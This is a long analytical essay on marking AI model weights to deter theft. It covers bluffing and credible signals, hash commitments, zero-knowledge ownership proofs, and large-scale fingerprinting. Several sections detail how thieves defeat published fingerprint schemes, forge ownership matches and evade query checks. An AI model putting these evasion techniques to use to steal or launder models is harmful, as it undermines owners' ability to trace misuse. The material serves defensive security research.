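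Their case study concerns honeypots, decoy computers that legitimate users never touch, so any visitor is probably an intruder. Real systems normally look busy and decoys look idle, but a defender can fake activity on a decoy or suppress it on a real system. In their main example, the attacker has a detector that catches 90% of disguised systems and wrongly flags 30% of undisguised ones.

The attacker's best response depends on how common decoys are. When decoys make up less than about 19% of systems, the attacker strikes regardless of the alarm, because a system is probably real even if the alarm sounds. Between 19% and 67%, the attacker trusts a system's appearance when the alarm is quiet and usually distrusts it when the alarm sounds. Above 67%, the attacker stays away whether or not the alarm sounds.

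A defender sometimes does better when its deception leaks more evidence. In a numerical example from Pawlick and colleagues, when 10% of systems were decoys, the defender did best against an attacker with the most accurate of three detectors. An attacker with a poor detector ignored it and attacked every system, while one with a good detector acted on it and sometimes withdrew. When 40% were decoys, the defender did best against the least accurate detector. The paper concludes that defenders should not always try to eliminate leaks.

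The same arithmetic can make an honest claim about marks deter theft again. Suppose, as before, that half of developers mark and all of them claim to, but that the thief now has a detector as good as the one above. If it raises an alarm, the thief's belief in the mark falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If it stays quiet, the belief rises to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05) = 0.875, the expected loss is 105, and the thief holds back. The claim now protects 70% of the developers who really mark and 10% of the bluffers, where before it protected nobody. Owners of real marks should therefore welcome anything that tends to expose false claims.

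Another of the paper's results applies less well to marked model weights. Pawlick and colleagues found that detectors tuned to catch most lies, even with more false alarms, encourage more honest signalling than detectors tuned to avoid false alarms. They compare detectors using a formula that assumes nothing about marks. Suppose two detectors have equal overall quality, but one catches 90% of fakes with 30% false alarms and the other catches 70% with 10%. If the attacker's two possible mistakes are equally bad for it, the formula gives truthful messages 75% of the time with the first detector and 25% with the second. But their defender always wants the attacker to guess wrong, while the owner of a real mark wants the thief to guess right, so the owner has different reasons for honesty.

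### What is worth bluffing about

Bluffs about whether a mark exists are probably rare, because marking a model costs little. This is an inference, and nobody appears to have studied how developers actually behave. If Brown and colleagues are right that stamping a copy takes a fraction of a second, a developer willing to announce a mark saves almost nothing by not planting one. Storing keys and training staff to read the marks adds some cost, but it is small beside the cost of the model. A thief who hears a competent developer claim a mark should therefore mostly believe it.

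The exception is a model that was stolen before the developer marked it. The developer can only bluff that the stolen copy is marked, perhaps hoping to discourage the thief from selling access.

The most doubtful part of an announcement is likely to be the claim that the mark will survive deliberate removal, because such a mark is easy to claim but may be expensive or impossible to make. In the running example, a thief who is sure the model is marked still steals it if the mark's chance of survival is below one third. Suppose the thief thinks half of all claims of robustness are inflated, and expects marks to survive 10% of the time when the claim is inflated and 60% of the time when it isn't. The average chance of survival is 35%, the expected loss is 105, and the theft doesn't pay. If the thief thinks 60% of the claims are inflated, the average falls to 30%, the expected loss falls to 90,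 and the theft pays.

A developer can overstate a mark's strength without lying. It may call the mark robust after testing only accidental damage, as Brown and colleagues did. It may not know how well the mark would resist a skilled thief, so overconfidence is hard to tell from bluffing. The thief can't easily check the claim either, because reading the mark or confirming its removal normally requires the key.

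### The cost of being caught

Iraq's dealings with weapons inspectors in the 1990s show how exposure undermines later claims. In July 1991, according to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam ordered the secret destruction of large numbers of undeclared weapons, and Iraq kept no proper record of it. When Iraq later said that the weapons were gone, it couldn't prove this, and the sanctions continued. One of Saddam's advisers, Amir al-Sa'adi, thought the decision had harmed Iraq as much as invading Kuwait.

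Iraq then damaged its credibility further. On 1 July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents in bulk but denied turning them into weapons. Five weeks later Husayn Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Expecting him to talk, the regime withdrew its declaration and led UN inspectors to boxes of documents on his chicken farm, to make it look as if he alone had hidden them. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as though someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look long undisturbed. The Iraq Survey Group found that the release of the documents had destroyed international confidence in Iraq's later declarations, including its fuller declaration of February 1996, which Iraq regarded as a gesture of goodwill.

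A developer caught in a false claim would face the same problem with every later model, including those it really had marked. The scandal could also make other developers' claims less believable. In the running example, if thieves assumed that one in ten developers without marks bluffs, they would put the probability that a claim is true at 0.91, which is enough to deter them. If the scandal convinced them that the figure was closer to four in ten, that probability would fall to 0.71, and they would no longer be deterred, even when a developer was telling the truth.

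False technical claims can also bring legal action. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of artificial intelligence. The firms paid a combined $400,000 in civil penalties. Both were small, and the statements were about services they sold to clients. A false claim about weight security made to investors in a large AI developer could cost far more, if a regulator or court judged the claim important to those investors. An owner that stays deliberately ambiguous is safer from legal action because it has made no specific claim that could be disproved.

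*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) analyses how large such a penalty has to be. It considers a state that threatens to fight for a prize and suffers an "audience cost", such as public humiliation, if it backs down when challenged. A weak state that bluffs keeps the prize if the challenger stays away, and incurs the audience cost otherwise. Bluffing stops when the cost, weighted by the chance of incurring it, exceeds the value of the prize, weighted by the chance of keeping it. In one example, a challenger who is sure that the defender will fight has a 40% chance of staying away, and the weak state values the prize at 0.8. The cost must then be at least (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.8, or about 0.53, to deter a bluff.

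If the largest possible audience cost is below the level needed for honest signals, weak states bluff some or all of the time, challengers doubt even strong states, and war becomes more likely than it would be if signals were honest. Raising the cost slightly can make the defender worse off on average, because if every weak state still bluffs, the only effect is that those whose bluffs are called suffer a larger loss.

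A developer's bluff is harder to expose than a state's. In the model, a challenge immediately shows whether the state will fight, but a stolen model may never resurface. Even if it does, a developer that can't read its mark can say that the thief removed it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a false claim lowers the risk of a $500 million theft by ten percentage points, making it worth $50 million to the developer, and that the chance of exposure is 5%. The penalty, including damage to the developer's reputation, would have to exceed $1 billion for the bluff to lose money on average. The two advisers' fines were far smaller, so a thief has little reason to assume that fear of the law keeps developers honest.

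### Choosing the signal before knowing the answer

Sawada and colleagues also propose a way to signal honestly when penalties are too small. A state can make itself credible by visibly spending money, for example on military exercises. Without a prior commitment, a strong state has to spend enough that a weak one wouldn't copy it, which is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 in the example above. But before a state knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it could commit to a rule for which signal it will send in each case, while remaining free to fight or back down. The rule prevents a weak state from copying a strong one, so the signals only have to look different, and the cheapest one available is enough, at a cost of 0.1 in the example.

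The meaning of the signal can then reverse, so that its absence indicates strength. If a state is more likely to be strong than weak, signaling only when weak has the lowest average cost because the state signals less often. With an 80% chance of being strong, signaling only when strong costs 0.08 on average, and signaling only when weak costs 0.02.

Sawada and colleagues suggest using laws and automated systems to make such rules binding. The American DEFCON scale already goes part of the way by linking levels of threat to visible and costly military preparations. During the Cuban missile crisis, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, warned that the Soviet Union would immediately notice any reduction in readiness and read meaning into it.

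A developer planting a new mark is in a similar position, because it doesn't yet know how well the mark will hold up. It could commit in advance to letting an outside team attack the mark in every model it releases, and to publishing the result either way. If most marks survived, it could instead commit to announcing only failures. Silence would then mean that the mark had passed, whereas when disclosure is voluntary, silence suggests a weak mark, because developers with good marks are free to advertise them.

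In the running example, where half of developers mark their weights, an auditor who certified only marked models would protect half of all models from the thief. An auditor who also certified one unmarked model in five would protect 60%. Thieves who knew this rate would believe that a certified model was marked with probability 0.83, which is exactly the threshold for deterring them. If the auditor certified any more unmarked models, the certificate would protect nothing. Choosing the best rate therefore requires knowing the thief's threshold exactly. Sawada and colleagues assume a range of challengers, some of whom nothing will deter, and find that full honesty is best, provided that added confidence in the defender's strength brings increasing returns.

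Certification can also weaken deterrence. If thieves already believed that five in six developers marked their weights, they would be deterred from stealing from any developer, and an honest audit would only reveal which ones were unprotected. Deliberate ambiguity would be the better policy in that case, but nothing public suggests that thieves believe this.

Sawada and colleagues assume that the defender can't break its own rule, and leave the case where it can for later work. This assumption is weak for a company, because a developer that learns its mark has failed has a strong incentive to delay the announcement or rewrite the policy. Thieves will therefore believe the rule only if someone else has the power to publish the result.

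## Proving that a mark exists without revealing it

A developer that wants thieves to believe its marks exist can try to prove it. Cryptographers generally follow Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. If a mark met that standard, its owner could publish the method and use the secret key to prove facts about a model.

A developer may announce that its weights carry a mark, that the mark will survive a thief's efforts to remove it, and that the developer will look for copies. Each claim needs its own proof, and most published tools address only the first.

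### How an owner can fake a match

Anyone who chooses a secret key after seeing a model can make the two match, so a match alone is not strong evidence of a mark. In Brown and colleagues' watermark, the owner reads each bit by multiplying the chosen weights by a row of random signs and adding up the results. In an unmarked file, each total is as likely to be positive as negative. A forger can draw random rows until one gives the desired bit, which takes two draws per bit on average, or about 1,280 for all 640 bits. The forged totals would be weaker than those of a real mark, but the forger can strengthen them by changing signs to agree with the weights. With a million weights, changing roughly 4,000 signs in each row would be enough.

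A thief in court could therefore argue that the owner made up the key after finding the model. The thief could also forge a key for the stolen copy and accuse the owner of copying it. Either tactic makes punishment less likely.

Query checks have a similar weakness. In these checks, an accuser shows a judge a set of test inputs and claims that only a stolen model would answer them in a particular way. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested six such schemes on image classifiers, using adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. An adversarial example made for one model often fools others, so a dishonest accuser can make 100 of these images, register them as its secret test, and wait for other people to train models that make the same mistakes.

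The judge needs a threshold for how many matching answers count as proof. Liu and colleagues' most realistic threshold is halfway between the scores of innocent and stolen models. For one scheme tested on small photographs, this threshold was 29%, but an innocent model with a different design and different training images gave the accuser's answer 94.3% of the time. False claims succeeded against all six schemes at this kind of threshold, and also against Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, Rekognition. Making the images for a false claim took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time to train a few helper models. *FIT-Print* (2025) also reports successful false claims against existing fingerprinting methods.

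These experiments show that a company can't prove theft just by saying that a model matched its secret test, even if the match is real. They don't show that false claims against large language models are equally easy, because they used image classifiers and Liu and colleagues assumed that the accuser had data similar to the suspect's training data.

### Committing to a key in advance

An owner can publish a hash commitment to the key in advance to show that they did not choose it afterwards. A hash function turns any file into a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

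Suppose the secret key is the word "hello". The standard function SHA-256 turns it into a code of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. The owner publishes the code on the day the model is released and keeps the word secret. When the owner later reveals the word, anyone can run the function and check that it gives the same code. If the owner tries to substitute "Hello" with a capital letter, the code begins 185f8db3, which doesn't match the published one.

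If the secret is a single word, a thief could quickly find it by hashing every word in the dictionary until one matches. The owner should therefore add 256 random bits before hashing, which makes guessing infeasible, and reveal them along with the key.

In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the owner commits to its identity, the model, the test inputs and the expected answers, all with a trusted timestamp. The judge accepts a claim only if the committed model and the suspect model both give the expected answers, the revealed secrets match the code, and the owner's timestamp is earlier than any the suspect has. The judge therefore rejects a claim from a thief who plants a new mark in a stolen copy, provided that the owner registered the model before the theft. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp.

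For a weight mark, the owner should also generate the positions and signs from a short secret seed, using a public formula, and commit to the seed. A forger then can't adjust individual signs, because changing the seed changes the whole table. A given seed would almost never produce a valid message from an unmarked file. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) uses a related defence that ties the marked weights to a hash of the watermark.

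But the timestamp doesn't stop the attack with adversarial images, because the accuser makes them before the innocent model exists. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several innocent models and reject any test that identifies them all as stolen, or else choose the test inputs itself. Both remedies require someone other than the owner to take part.

A commitment reveals almost nothing about the mark, but it also gives a thief little evidence that the mark exists. A developer that never marked its weights can publish the hash of a random string, and nobody will know until it has to reveal the string, which may never happen if no stolen copy turns up.

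Commitments could also support a developer's claim that it looks for copies. Each month, the developer could publish a hash of a log listing the services it had queried, then reveal the log a year later. Thieves would only then learn how often it searched and what kinds of service it covered. The log wouldn't prove that the queries took place, so an outside body would need to check some of them against the services' records or payments for access.

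### Zero-knowledge proofs

Revealing a committed key gives it to everyone, including the thief. A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner convince others that the mark exists without revealing the key. As Jandali, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*, an honest prover can convince a checker of a true statement, a dishonest prover can't convince the checker of a false one, and the checker learns only that the statement is true.

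Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023), in *ZKROWNN*, applied zero-knowledge proofs to marked neural networks. Their mark is in the values that one layer computes when the network processes secret inputs. To read it, the owner runs the model on those inputs as far as the marked layer, averages the values, multiplies the averages by a secret matrix and rounds each result to a zero or a one. The owner then compares these bits with the secret message.

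Sheybani and colleagues write the whole calculation as a list of arithmetic constraints. Software uses the list to make a short proof that the calculation was done correctly and that the bits matched. Anyone can check the proof with a verification key, a file that a trusted party prepares once for each calculation. They tested the method on a desktop computer with a 32-bit message in the first hidden layer of two small image classifiers.

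| | Network for handwritten digits | Network for small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 2,093,648 | 590,624 |
| One-time setup | 68 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Making the proof | 45 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 127 bytes | 127 bytes |
| Verification key | 16 MB | 35 KB |
| Checking the proof | 29 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |

The proofs are very small and quick to check, but the networks are also very small. The digit network has about 670,000 weights, and the proof covers only the 401,408 in the first layer. The model in Brown and colleagues' example has 1.8 trillion. The verification key is much larger for the digit network because the checker's input includes the weights, each of which adds about 40 bytes to the key. At that rate, a layer with a billion weights would need a key of about 40 GB.

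The need to supply the weights is a bigger obstacle to deterrence than the size of the files. If a thief has posted a stolen copy online, or a court has seized one, the owner can prove that those weights carry the mark. Before a theft, though, the owner is trying to keep the weights secret. It could publish only a hash of the weights and prove that the hashed file carries a mark, but the proof would have to include the hashing, which adds a great deal of computation. Customers and thieves would also have to trust that the hashed file is the model the company runs, and not a different model that carries the mark.

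Sheybani and colleagues assume that the prover follows the procedure honestly. Their design needs this assumption because the inputs, the matrix and the message are all secret. A dishonest prover could take a stranger's model, choose any inputs and any matrix, and claim the resulting 32 bits as its signature, and the proof would pass. To prevent this, the proof should also show that the secrets match a hash published before the suspect model existed.

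The trusted party is also a weak point. Whoever prepares the verification key uses random numbers that would let that person forge proofs, so the numbers must be destroyed afterwards. In a dispute between a company and a thief, the judge could prepare the key. For a public announcement, the company would need a party that everyone trusts.

Later work extends the idea mainly to marks in generated output. *PVMark* (2025) describes a way to prove that someone ran a text-watermark detector correctly without disclosing its key. *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) does something similar for code written by a model, and fixes the decoder during setup so that the prover can't swap it. Jandali and colleagues, whose team includes two of ZKROWNN's developers, present ownership proofs as part of an effort to make this cryptography practical for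 large language models. None of these papers demonstrates a zero-knowledge proof for a mark in the weights of a model with billions of parameters.

Zero-knowledge proofs suit text marks because the owner can examine a passage privately. They don't protect an ordinary query check, because the owner has to send the secret question to the suspect's server, which reveals it to the thief even if the judge learns nothing.

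### Spending one mark of many

If each query check uses up a question, the owner needs many questions. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, assume the worst case, in which a question becomes public and useless after a single check. They planted 24,576 question-and-answer pairs, which they call fingerprints, in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and measured no significant loss of performance.

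Earlier methods struggled to plant more than a few hundred marks, each a question paired with a particular answer. Some used strings of random words as questions, which a thief can easily filter out. Others paired an ordinary English sentence with a random answer, and the model lost quality as it was trained to give answers that would otherwise be very unlikely. Nasery and colleagues use ordinary sentences but choose answers that are sensible and slightly unusual. They list the model's possible next words in order of probability, skip the most likely ones until these account for 80% of the total, pick one of the next three at random, and train the model to give that answer.

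Their formula for false alarms shows how quickly an owner would use up the fingerprints. An unrelated model should give the right answer to any question at most one time in three. The chance that it answers all of ten questions correctly by accident is less than one in 7,000. But further training erases some of the fingerprints. When Nasery and colleagues planted 8,192 and then fine-tuned the model on ordinary data, just over 60% remained. If a suspect model answers six of ten questions correctly, the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 24% under the formula. If it answers 60 of 100 correctly, the chance falls below one in a million. At 100 questions per check, 8,192 fingerprints are enough for 81 checks. An owner would probably need fewer questions, because the limit of one in three is cautious. The original model gave the chosen answers an average probability of only 1.4%.

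If every customer's copy has different fingerprints, a group of customers can also evade detection by running their copies side by side and refusing to answer whenever the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues therefore give each fingerprint to a random subset of the copies, so that any group is likely to share some. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three colluding customers, they identified a member of the group almost every time once they used more than 2,048 fingerprints. The number of fingerprints that guarantees success grows very quickly with the size of the group. The main factor in their bound is 648 for three colluders and 500,000 for five, although running five models for every question would also multiply the group's computing costs by five.

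A developer with thousands of fingerprints can reveal a few as a demonstration and keep the rest secret. It could publish a separate hash of each fingerprint when it releases a model, then let an outsider choose ten at random. The developer would reveal the ten questions and answers, and anyone with access to the model could try them. If half of the hashes were fakes, the chance that all ten would work is about 1 in 1,000. Revealing ten would use up 0.04% of a stock of 24,576 fingerprints.

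This is the most convincing public proof of existence that a closed model allows, but the developer controls the server and could add software that recognises the committed questions and supplies the planned answers, leaving the weights unmarked. Liu and colleagues describe a scheme that deliberately works this way, changing a model's answers without changing the model. A thief who steals only the weights from a developer that does this gets an unmarked copy. To rule out such software, an outsider has to run the weights on equipment that the developer doesn't control.

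The demonstration also reveals the method. Seeing ten ordinary sentences with slightly odd endings won't help a thief recognise the other fingerprints, but the thief can then look for ways to make the model forget answers of that type.

### Testing by an outside body

An outside body with confidential access can check things that the public can't. It can load the weights onto its own machines, read the mark with the key, confirm that the marked file is the one customers use, and try to remove the mark. No AI developer is known to have put a weight mark through such a test, so anyone designing the test has to draw on related work.

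Liu and colleagues' advice for judges applies here, and each step removes an opportunity for the developer to rig the result. The body should set its threshold for a match before it receives any claims. It should train some unrelated models of its own to check that the mark doesn't appear in them. Where possible, it should also choose the secret questions.

The tester also has to publish what it finds, under an advance commitment of the kind that Sawada and colleagues' work suggests. The developer and the tester could publish a hash of the test plan and the date on which the tester will release the result, and the contract would give the developer no veto. Otherwise thieves would see only the successful tests and would have good reason to discount them. A short delay before publishing a failure would let the developer replace the mark in its current copies.

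A few failed attempts at removal can be strong evidence that a mark would deter theft. In the running example, a thief who is certain the mark exists is deterred if it has more than a one-third chance of surviving. If the true chance were less than a third, three teams trying to remove the mark would all fail less than 1 time in 27. After 20 failures with no successes, the tester could say with 95% confidence that the chance of removal was below 14%.

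These calculations assume that the teams work independently and are as skilled and well equipped as the thieves. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. Teams trained on the same literature will tend to try the same attacks, and a tester may have a month and a modest budget, while a thief who holds a file can spend years on it.

The test lets more people learn the method, and one of them may leak it. The developer can reduce the damage from a leak by giving the tester a copy marked with a separate key and keeping the keys of its working copies secret. The tester can then measure how well the mark survives, and separately confirm that the working copies carry one.

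### Open contests and the SDMI challenge

A developer can also invite the public to attack a mark by releasing an expendable model, marked by the same method with a different key, and offering a prize to anyone who removes the mark without ruining the model. The real models' keys would stay secret, and the public would try far more ideas than one hired team could.

In 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music companies, ran a contest of this type. It challenged the public to break six technologies, four of which were audio watermarks. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, took part with colleagues from Princeton and Rice universities.

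In *Reading Between the Lines*, their own account, Craver, McGregor and colleagues report that SDMI supplied three two-minute recordings for each watermark: an unmarked song, the same song with the mark, and a different song with the mark. Contestants had to remove the mark from the third recording while keeping its sound, and an online checker told them whether each attempt had succeeded. They had about three weeks. SDMI didn't describe how the marks worked or release the software for planting or reading them.

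The team defeated all four watermarks, as SDMI's checker confirmed. For the one labelled Technology A, they calculated how the mark had changed the frequencies of the first song and reversed that change in the other. This required almost no understanding of the method. Further analysis suggested that the mark consisted of faint echoes whose delays kept changing. This led them to search for patents, and they found one that seemed to describe the scheme, from which they learned who had probably developed it. The patent also suggested that the delays jumped between fixed values. This helped the team work out that the delays changed every fiftieth of a second and appeared to repeat after 16 steps.

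The other technologies took less work to defeat. Technology B left gaps at certain frequencies, and the team filled them with random values. Technology C added short bursts of sound around 1,350 hertz, which the team removed with a filter or avoided by shifting the pitch by about a quarter of a tone. They beat Technology F by stretching and squeezing the recording in time by no more than 0.6 milliseconds, a distortion they had first devised to undo a side effect of Technology A.

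The result is slightly less damning than it sounds. Some people disputed whether the altered recordings sounded good enough, although both attacks on Technology C passed SDMI's listening tests. SDMI had also given the team a song with and without the mark, which made the analysis much easier. But Craver and colleagues point out that SDMI provided less information than a real pirate would have, and that its rules excluded one promising attack. The marks seemed designed to show whether someone had compressed a recording, so a pirate could have repaired the damaged part of a mark instead of removing it, but the checker counted only removal.

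SDMI offered a small cash payment to successful contestants who signed a confidentiality agreement. Felten's team turned it down so that they could publish. On 9 April 2001, SDMI's lawyer warned them that disclosing what they had learned could expose them to legal action under US copyright law, according to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*. On 26 April, Felten (2001) told a workshop in Pittsburgh that they would not present their paper, although its reviewers had enthusiastically recommended it. IT World Canada reports that they eventually presented it at a security conference in Washington.

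Thieves have no reason to be impressed by a contest that nobody appears to have won if the organiser can silence the winners. A developer running a contest would need to give up that power at the start, ideally by having someone else judge it and announce the result.

As with the pair of recordings, someone who has the same model with and without a mark can subtract one file from the other to see exactly which weights changed. Two copies with different marks are nearly as useful, because they differ only where one mark or the other has changed a weight. If an owner marks each server's copy separately, as Brown and colleagues propose, a thief who breaks into two servers could obtain such a pair. A contest that released only one marked copy would therefore test the mark less severely than a real theft might.

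Contests also attract the wrong sample of attackers. An academic team wants to publish, and a hobbyist may want the prize, but an intelligence service that knows how to remove a mark gains more by keeping quiet. It can also read the methods that entrants publish. A larger prize makes an unbroken mark better evidence that commercial thieves can't remove it, but hardly any prize would tempt a state that wants to use a stolen model.

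### Attacks that nobody has tried

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a mark is readable today, and a contest can show that certain people failed to remove it, but neither can show that the mark will withstand an untried method. Felten's team beat Technology F with a trick they had developed for Technology A, and a designer who tested F against every attack known at the time might well have missed it. Encryption has the same limitation in principle, but the mathematical problems behind common ciphers have resisted decades of open attack. Marks in large language models have been tested for only a few years, and a thief can alter the weights in any way that leaves the model useful.

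The owner can't update a stolen file, so a thief can also wait for somebody to publish a reliable way to remove the mark. In the running example, a thief who is certain that the mark exists gives it a 0.4 chance of surviving and expects to lose 120 against a gain of 100. Suppose the thief also thinks there is a 10% chance each year that somebody will publish such a method. After two years, the mark's chance of surviving is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324, and the expected loss is 97. A thief willing to leave the model unused for two years would no longer be deterred, provided that the model kept its full value.

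Waiting probably wouldn't help the thief. If newer models cut the gain from the old one to 50 in that time, the theft still doesn't pay, and the mark only had to last as long as the model was worth stealing. But a state that wants to study how the model was built, or use it for something that doesn't need the latest model, may be able to wait much longer.

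## Whether a mark survives a thief who knows the method

Kerckhoffs's principle comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 study of military ciphers. He expected an army's cipher system to fall into enemy hands eventually, and wanted officers to be able to memorise the key and change it at will. A mark's method can also leak, through an employee or, as happened with one of the music industry's watermarks, through a patent.

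But a mark's key has to do more than a cipher's. A thief can defeat a mark by destroying it without ever reading it, while someone who intercepts an encrypted message gains little by scrambling it. A secret key protects a mark from this only if thieves can't do enough damage to destroy the mark without knowing where it is.

### What researchers assume the thief knows

Tests of marks differ mainly in how much the thief knows. In the mildest tests, the thief knows nothing and alters the copy for unrelated reasons, such as fine-tuning it for a new task. Brown and colleagues tested their forensic watermark this way. In harder tests, the thief knows that a mark exists and tries to remove it without knowing its form. Only tests in which the thief knows the whole method but not the key meet Kerckhoffs's standard.

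In *Construction-Driven Injection*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that a thief may know a model is marked but doesn't know what the mark looks like. Their mark is a set of 132 secret questions with fixed answers, used in query checks. The questions mix words and grammar from languages such as Bengali, Thai and Polish, because Cui and colleagues suspect that further training in English or Chinese barely changes the parts of a model that handle less common languages. They didn't measure this directly, but their results fit the idea.

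The questions also have to escape the thief's notice, but ordinary English sentences can trigger the mark by accident. The mixed-language questions scored 96 on average on a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, compared with 1,302 for gibberish questions, and nothing triggered the mark by accident in tests across 12 languages.

A model with nine billion parameters at first gave the right answer to 99.55% of the questions used to check for the mark. It still did so for 88% and 94% of them after two kinds of fine-tuning, and for about 95% after its weights were stored at lower precision. Deleting the 30% of weights closest to zero cut the figure to 68%, and deleting 40% cut it to 17%, though a thief would delete 40% only if the model still worked well without them. The mark lasted less well in a model about a tenth the size, where an average of 56% of the answers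 survived the same changes.

These results give little evidence about whether the mark survives a thief who has read *Construction-Driven Injection* and knows that the questions mix languages. The method is now public, so owners who use it will face such thieves.

### Ten marks against a thief who has read the papers

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) assumes a thief who has the stolen weights, sells access to the model online, and can reproduce the owner's procedure for making the marks, but doesn't know which questions and answers the owner's random choices produced. The owner can test the model only by sending questions to the thief's server. The paper also assumes that the thief has no other model of the same quality. A thief who had one could use it to reword every answer, but would have had little reason to steal.

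The researchers attacked ten published schemes in models of about one billion and eight billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They measured the share of the owner's questions that failed to reveal the mark, and the harm to the model's scores on four standard tests of instruction following, mathematics, science and general knowledge. With their best attack, all the questions failed for eight schemes, and 94% and 65% failed for the other two. The model usually lost less than 10% of its score, and often less than 5%.

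Nasery and colleagues trace the failure of all ten schemes to four weaknesses, each shared by a whole family of schemes. Many owners look for one memorised answer, word for word. The model tends to be unnaturally confident when it gives a memorised answer. Some schemes rely on questions that no real customer would type. Others leave a statistical pattern that also appears in answers to ordinary questions, where a thief can study it. Because every scheme has at least one of these weaknesses, a thief might not need to know which scheme the owner chose. But guarding against all four at once could reduce the model's quality more than guarding against one.

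Some of the 100% figures depend on a strict check. If the owner accepts the right answer anywhere in the reply, the attacks on two schemes, FPEdit and Chain & Hash, defeated only about 90% and 95% of the questions. Some of the main results are also uncertain because they come from models with only 16 marks. If all 16 fail, the true survival rate could still be as high as 17% (with 95% confidence and independent marks), and an owner with thousands of marks could still identify a stolen model at that rate. If all 128 marks failed in a larger test, the upper limit would fall to about 2%, which is hard to tell from the rate at which an unmarked model might give the answers by luck.

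The ten schemes include one that Nasery, working with other colleagues, used to plant 24,576 fingerprints with sensible but unusual answers in Llama. For that scheme and two others, the results can be compared with tests in which the thief only trained the copy further.

| Scheme | Answers surviving ordinary further training | Answers surviving a thief who knows the method |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional fingerprints (fixed template questions) | 100% | 0% |
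| FPEdit (short phrases written directly into the weights) | 78% to 85% | about 10% |
| Sensible but unusual answers | just over 60% | 0% |

The models and matching rules differ between the columns, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap. These marks seemed strong mostly because the thief did not know the method. An owner who relies on one has to keep the method secret, which rules out published methods.

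A better design could remove some of the weaknesses. Nasery and colleagues recommend questions that look like ordinary traffic, answers that don't stand out in the model's own probabilities, checks that don't require exact wording, and marks that are independent of one another, so that finding one doesn't expose the rest. The second recommendation can make a mark less durable. Learning an answer thoroughly makes the model's confidence in it conspicuous, but a weakly learned answer tends to be forgotten when somebody trains the model further.

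### When evasion is not escape

The percentages are for single questions, but an owner can ask many. The scheme that lost only 65% of its answers trains the model to leave a faint statistical pattern in its answers on one subject, healthcare in this test, rather than to memorise replies. The owner counts an answer as marked if an unmarked model would show a pattern that strong less than 1% of the time. If the thief hides the pattern in 65% of answers and the owner asks 20 questions, about seven answers should still count as marked. An unmarked model would produce that many less than once in a billion tries, provided the answers are independent. Nasery and colleagues warn that asking repeatedly might reveal the subject to the thief, who could then block questions about it.

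In the scheme with the 94% result, the owner teaches a model false facts about novels that don't exist, then asks who their heroes are. With 16 such facts, the owner could expect one correct answer after the attack, which is already suspicious because an unrelated model would hardly ever guess the name. When the owner could ask each question in four different wordings, the attack still defeated about 95% of the facts in a Qwen model but only about 70% in a Llama model.

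The attacks control which questions reach the model and which answers leave it, but the marks stay in the weights. An owner who obtained the stolen file, from a public site or a police seizure, could run it with ordinary software and ask the same questions, and the marks should work as they did before the theft. Nasery and colleagues did not test weight checks, and they leave attacks on marks of that type to future work.

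In the running example, a thief who is certain the model is marked faces an expected loss of 1,000 times the chance that the owner examines the copy and can still read the mark. The theft stops being worthwhile when that chance exceeds one in ten. If the mark uses one of the eight defeated schemes, a thief who serves the model through a website and never lets the file out can bring that chance near zero. If the thief thinks there is a 15% chance that the file will reach the owner with its marks intact, the expected loss is 150 and the theft isn't worthwhile.

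### Keeping part of the secret outside the model

A thief with the weights has everything the owner put in them. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps part of the mark outside the weights. It assumes that the thief controls every answer the model gives and may share the owner's questions with other thieves after a court case.

The scheme needs an honest registration authority and an honest judge. The authority picks a random key of 32 hexadecimal characters, one of about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. It uses the key to derive an encoder, a small program that scrambles a passage of text into a meaningless string and is never built into the model. The owner trains the model to turn such strings back into the original text, with an error-correcting code added so that a damaged reply can still be read.

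To check a suspect, the judge scrambles a passage that the authority has kept secret, sends the scrambled text to the suspect's service and compares the decoded reply with the original. A close match is enough, so changing a few words doesn't help the thief. The judge uses a new passage each time, which limits what a thief can learn from an earlier case.

Xiong and colleagues tested the scheme on 12 models with up to 13 billion parameters. The scheme identified the marked model every time after fine-tuning, after attempts to make the model forget a question that had leaked, and after a thief had deleted, added or replaced words in the replies. The identification rates of two older schemes fell as low as 0% in some of these tests. A key that differed from the real one by a single character never triggered the mark.

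Marking the 13-billion-parameter model took five minutes on one A100 processor. Xiong and colleagues describe the harm to performance as minimal. On a standard set of language tests, three of the four models they list lost between one and three points, but the fourth, Mistral 7B, fell from 64% to 55%, which a developer would probably not accept.

The scrambled strings are also a weakness because they look nothing like a customer's request. Nasery and colleagues completely defeated three of the ten schemes they attacked because those schemes relied on unnatural questions. They didn't attack iSeal, and Xiong and colleagues' main experiments focus on thieves who tamper with the model or its answers, not on thieves who refuse to answer strange questions. Refusing might look bad in court, where a judge can order a defendant to cooperate, but it would defeat an owner's quiet checks of services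 before any case began.

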